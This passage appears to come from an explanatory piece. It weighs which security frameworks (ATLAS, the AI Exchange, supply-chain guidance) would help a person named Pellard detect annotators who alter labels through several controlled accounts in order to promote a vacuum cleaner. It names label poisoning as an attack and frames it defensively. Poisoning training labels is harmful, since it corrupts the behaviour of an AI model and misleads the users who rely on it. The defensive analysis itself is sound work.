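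For the annotators, Pellard's own list would show that several hundred strangers can set labels. ATLAS lists altered labels as a recognised attack, and its entries on accounts suggest that one person may control several of them. The AI Exchange adds a record of who labelled each batch. The supply-chain guidance adds audit rights, which Pellard could use to request votes and skipped pairs by account. Pellard would still have to devise random assignment and a limit on votes per product itself, because those depend on knowing that the attacker wants to sell a vacuum cleaner.
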